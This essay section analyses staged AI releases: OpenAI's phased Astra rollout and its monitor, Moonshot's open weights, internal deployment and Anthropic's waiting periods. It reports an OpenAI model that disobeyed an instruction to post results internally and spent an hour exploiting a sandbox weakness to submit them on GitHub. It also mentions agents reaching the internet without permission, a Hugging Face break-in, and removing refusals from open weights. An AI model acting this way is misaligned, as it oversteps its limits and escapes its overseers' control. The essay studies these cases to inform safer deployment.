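OpenAI's release of Astra followed a careful sequence but lacked rules for moving from one step to the next. The table combines OpenAI's announcements with press reports, including Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

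| Date in 2026 | Who could use Astra | Condition stated for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| From 7 August | OpenAI staff, with work paused unless it met stricter security requirements | The paused work had to move to systems that met the requirements |
| From 3 September | A limited set of organisations, with a small group of testers for advanced cybersecurity work | None in OpenAI's launch-week safety posts |
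| "In the coming days" | Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers | None in those posts |
| Afterwards | More defenders, through a programme called Daybreak Blue | None in those posts |

The August pause was to last until the affected work moved to the new systems, and OpenAI kept to that condition for a while. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the work was still paused on 18 August, eleven days later, because it had not yet moved.

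The steps for outside access looked more like a schedule. OpenAI announced their order before the first organisation had used the model, and in its posts of 1 and 3 September it named no result that would stop or reverse the sequence. It may have had an internal rule for this.

The first step may instead have been meant to give defenders a head start. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited initial access to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, and Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* described the first users as cybersecurity customers. A head start can make the next stage safer even if the developer learns nothing from it, because defenders repair some of the flaws that attackers would have used. But a few days is very little time to find flaws in widely used software,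 fix them and distribute the fixes, so the benefit was probably small unless the defenders already knew what to look for.

OpenAI planned to adjust Astra's safeguards as it learned from the release. It expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that its monitor might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, users might be asked to review a paused task, while in the API the task would stop.

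Starting with strict safeguards and loosening them later is a good approach, because mistakes then show up first as customer complaints rather than break-ins. But if OpenAI loosened the safeguards while admitting more people, it would have had trouble telling which change caused any rise in misuse. A developer can avoid this by making one change at a time.

### Weights that cannot be recalled

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, made Kimi K3.1 Pro available on hosted servers in October 2026 and published its weights twelve days later. A developer can hold a release at the hosted stage or reverse it, but can't do either once the weights are public.

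METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* similarly points out that taking a model off a public API ends its misuse by outsiders, but the weights remain a risk as long as somebody might steal them, even if nobody is using the model. Publishing the weights makes them available to everyone.

The argument from a clean stage is weaker for published weights, because they can be used any number of times, whereas a hosted stage is followed by another of limited size. In the aircraft formula, the second term vanishes as *n* grows without limit, leaving only *p*₀. A developer can therefore justify publication only by its confidence that the model cannot cause the harm at all, however people alter it.

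Twelve days of hosted use can add little to that confidence, because people are using the model with its refusal training intact and behind whatever filters the host applies. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the filters and train the refusals away. To learn about the version that attackers will have, the developer must fine-tune the model for harmful tasks and test the result before publishing the weights.

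The hosted period can still reveal a dangerous ability that the developer missed, since many thousands of users will try things that no tester thought of. This helps only if the developer is willing to cancel the publication. Waiting longer also does fairly little harm, because people who want the model can already use it on the host's servers. If hosted access provides three-quarters of the benefit, withholding the weights forgoes only the remaining quarter. The loss ratio is therefore four times higher than if the model were withheld altogether, even before the developer allows for irreversibility. In the earlier example, this would require about 275 more clean trials.

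### Internal deployment as the first stage

A developer's own staff use most models before customers do. Staff are few and easy to monitor, and the developer can withdraw their access in an afternoon.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a stage of limited internal use for a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, did things during this stage that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results on GitHub.

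OpenAI withdrew access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that examines a whole session instead of one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards in the following weeks.

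This is how a stage should work, although the final check was weak. OpenAI had designed the safeguards around these failures, so a held-out set would have been a better test. OpenAI also didn't say how many failures the safeguards had to catch before staff could use the model again.

The episode also shows that a model can affect the outside world even during an internal stage. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries built on it. The consequences were harmless this time, but OpenAI could not have undone serious ones.

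METR mainly argues that a developer can cause harm before any release. Somebody could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent any of these. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and to forecast those capabilities before training. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation, has since confirmed that harm can occur before release. Yet *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that the people who write rules for AI have given internal deployment much less attention than it deserves.

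A developer that holds a model back from the public while its staff keep using it may make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the most dangerous use of a capable model is to build the next one, which happens inside the company. If the public version falls months behind, outsiders can't see what the company's models can do or prepare for it, and power concentrates in the few people with access. The post cites Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had been using internally since 24 February 2026 and had not released publicly four months later.

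The post proposes that companies release models that are close to automating AI research to the public before using them for that research, which reverses the usual order. Competitors could then use the models to speed up their own work, which the post calls plausibly the biggest drawback, and criminals would also get them sooner. This order would make little sense for a model like Astra, which attackers could use immediately. But the argument shows that "internal" use is too broad to be a single stage. A developer can let staff use a model for office work while keeping it away from research on its successor, and decide on each use according to how much damage the model could do there.

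### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

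The purpose is to slow the process by which AI improves AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow development enough to steer safely, but considers stopping it neither feasible nor desirable. Critics doubt that a wait of this length would slow it enough. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days inadequate almost beyond words.

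A waiting period could also serve as a stage, since Anthropic's rule lets staff use the new model for other work in the meantime. As Häggström quotes it, though, the rule ends the wait after fourteen days even if what happens during them is alarming, unless some other policy applies. Amodei attached a looser condition to another delay. Anthropic has put off the initial training of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

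A fixed period has an advantage over a condition that depends on judgement, because executives under pressure can persuade themselves that the evidence is good enough. The number of days elapsed isn't open to interpretation, and an outside assessor can easily check it. The best rule would probably combine the two, with a minimum period that nobody can shorten and a list of results that would extend it.

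OpenAI's experience in the summer gives some idea of how long the minimum wait should be. An internal team first saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, and on 19 July the company began the investigation that uncovered the break-in. A 14-day wait starting from the first warning would have ended more than a month before that investigation began, while a 60-day wait would have ended shortly after.
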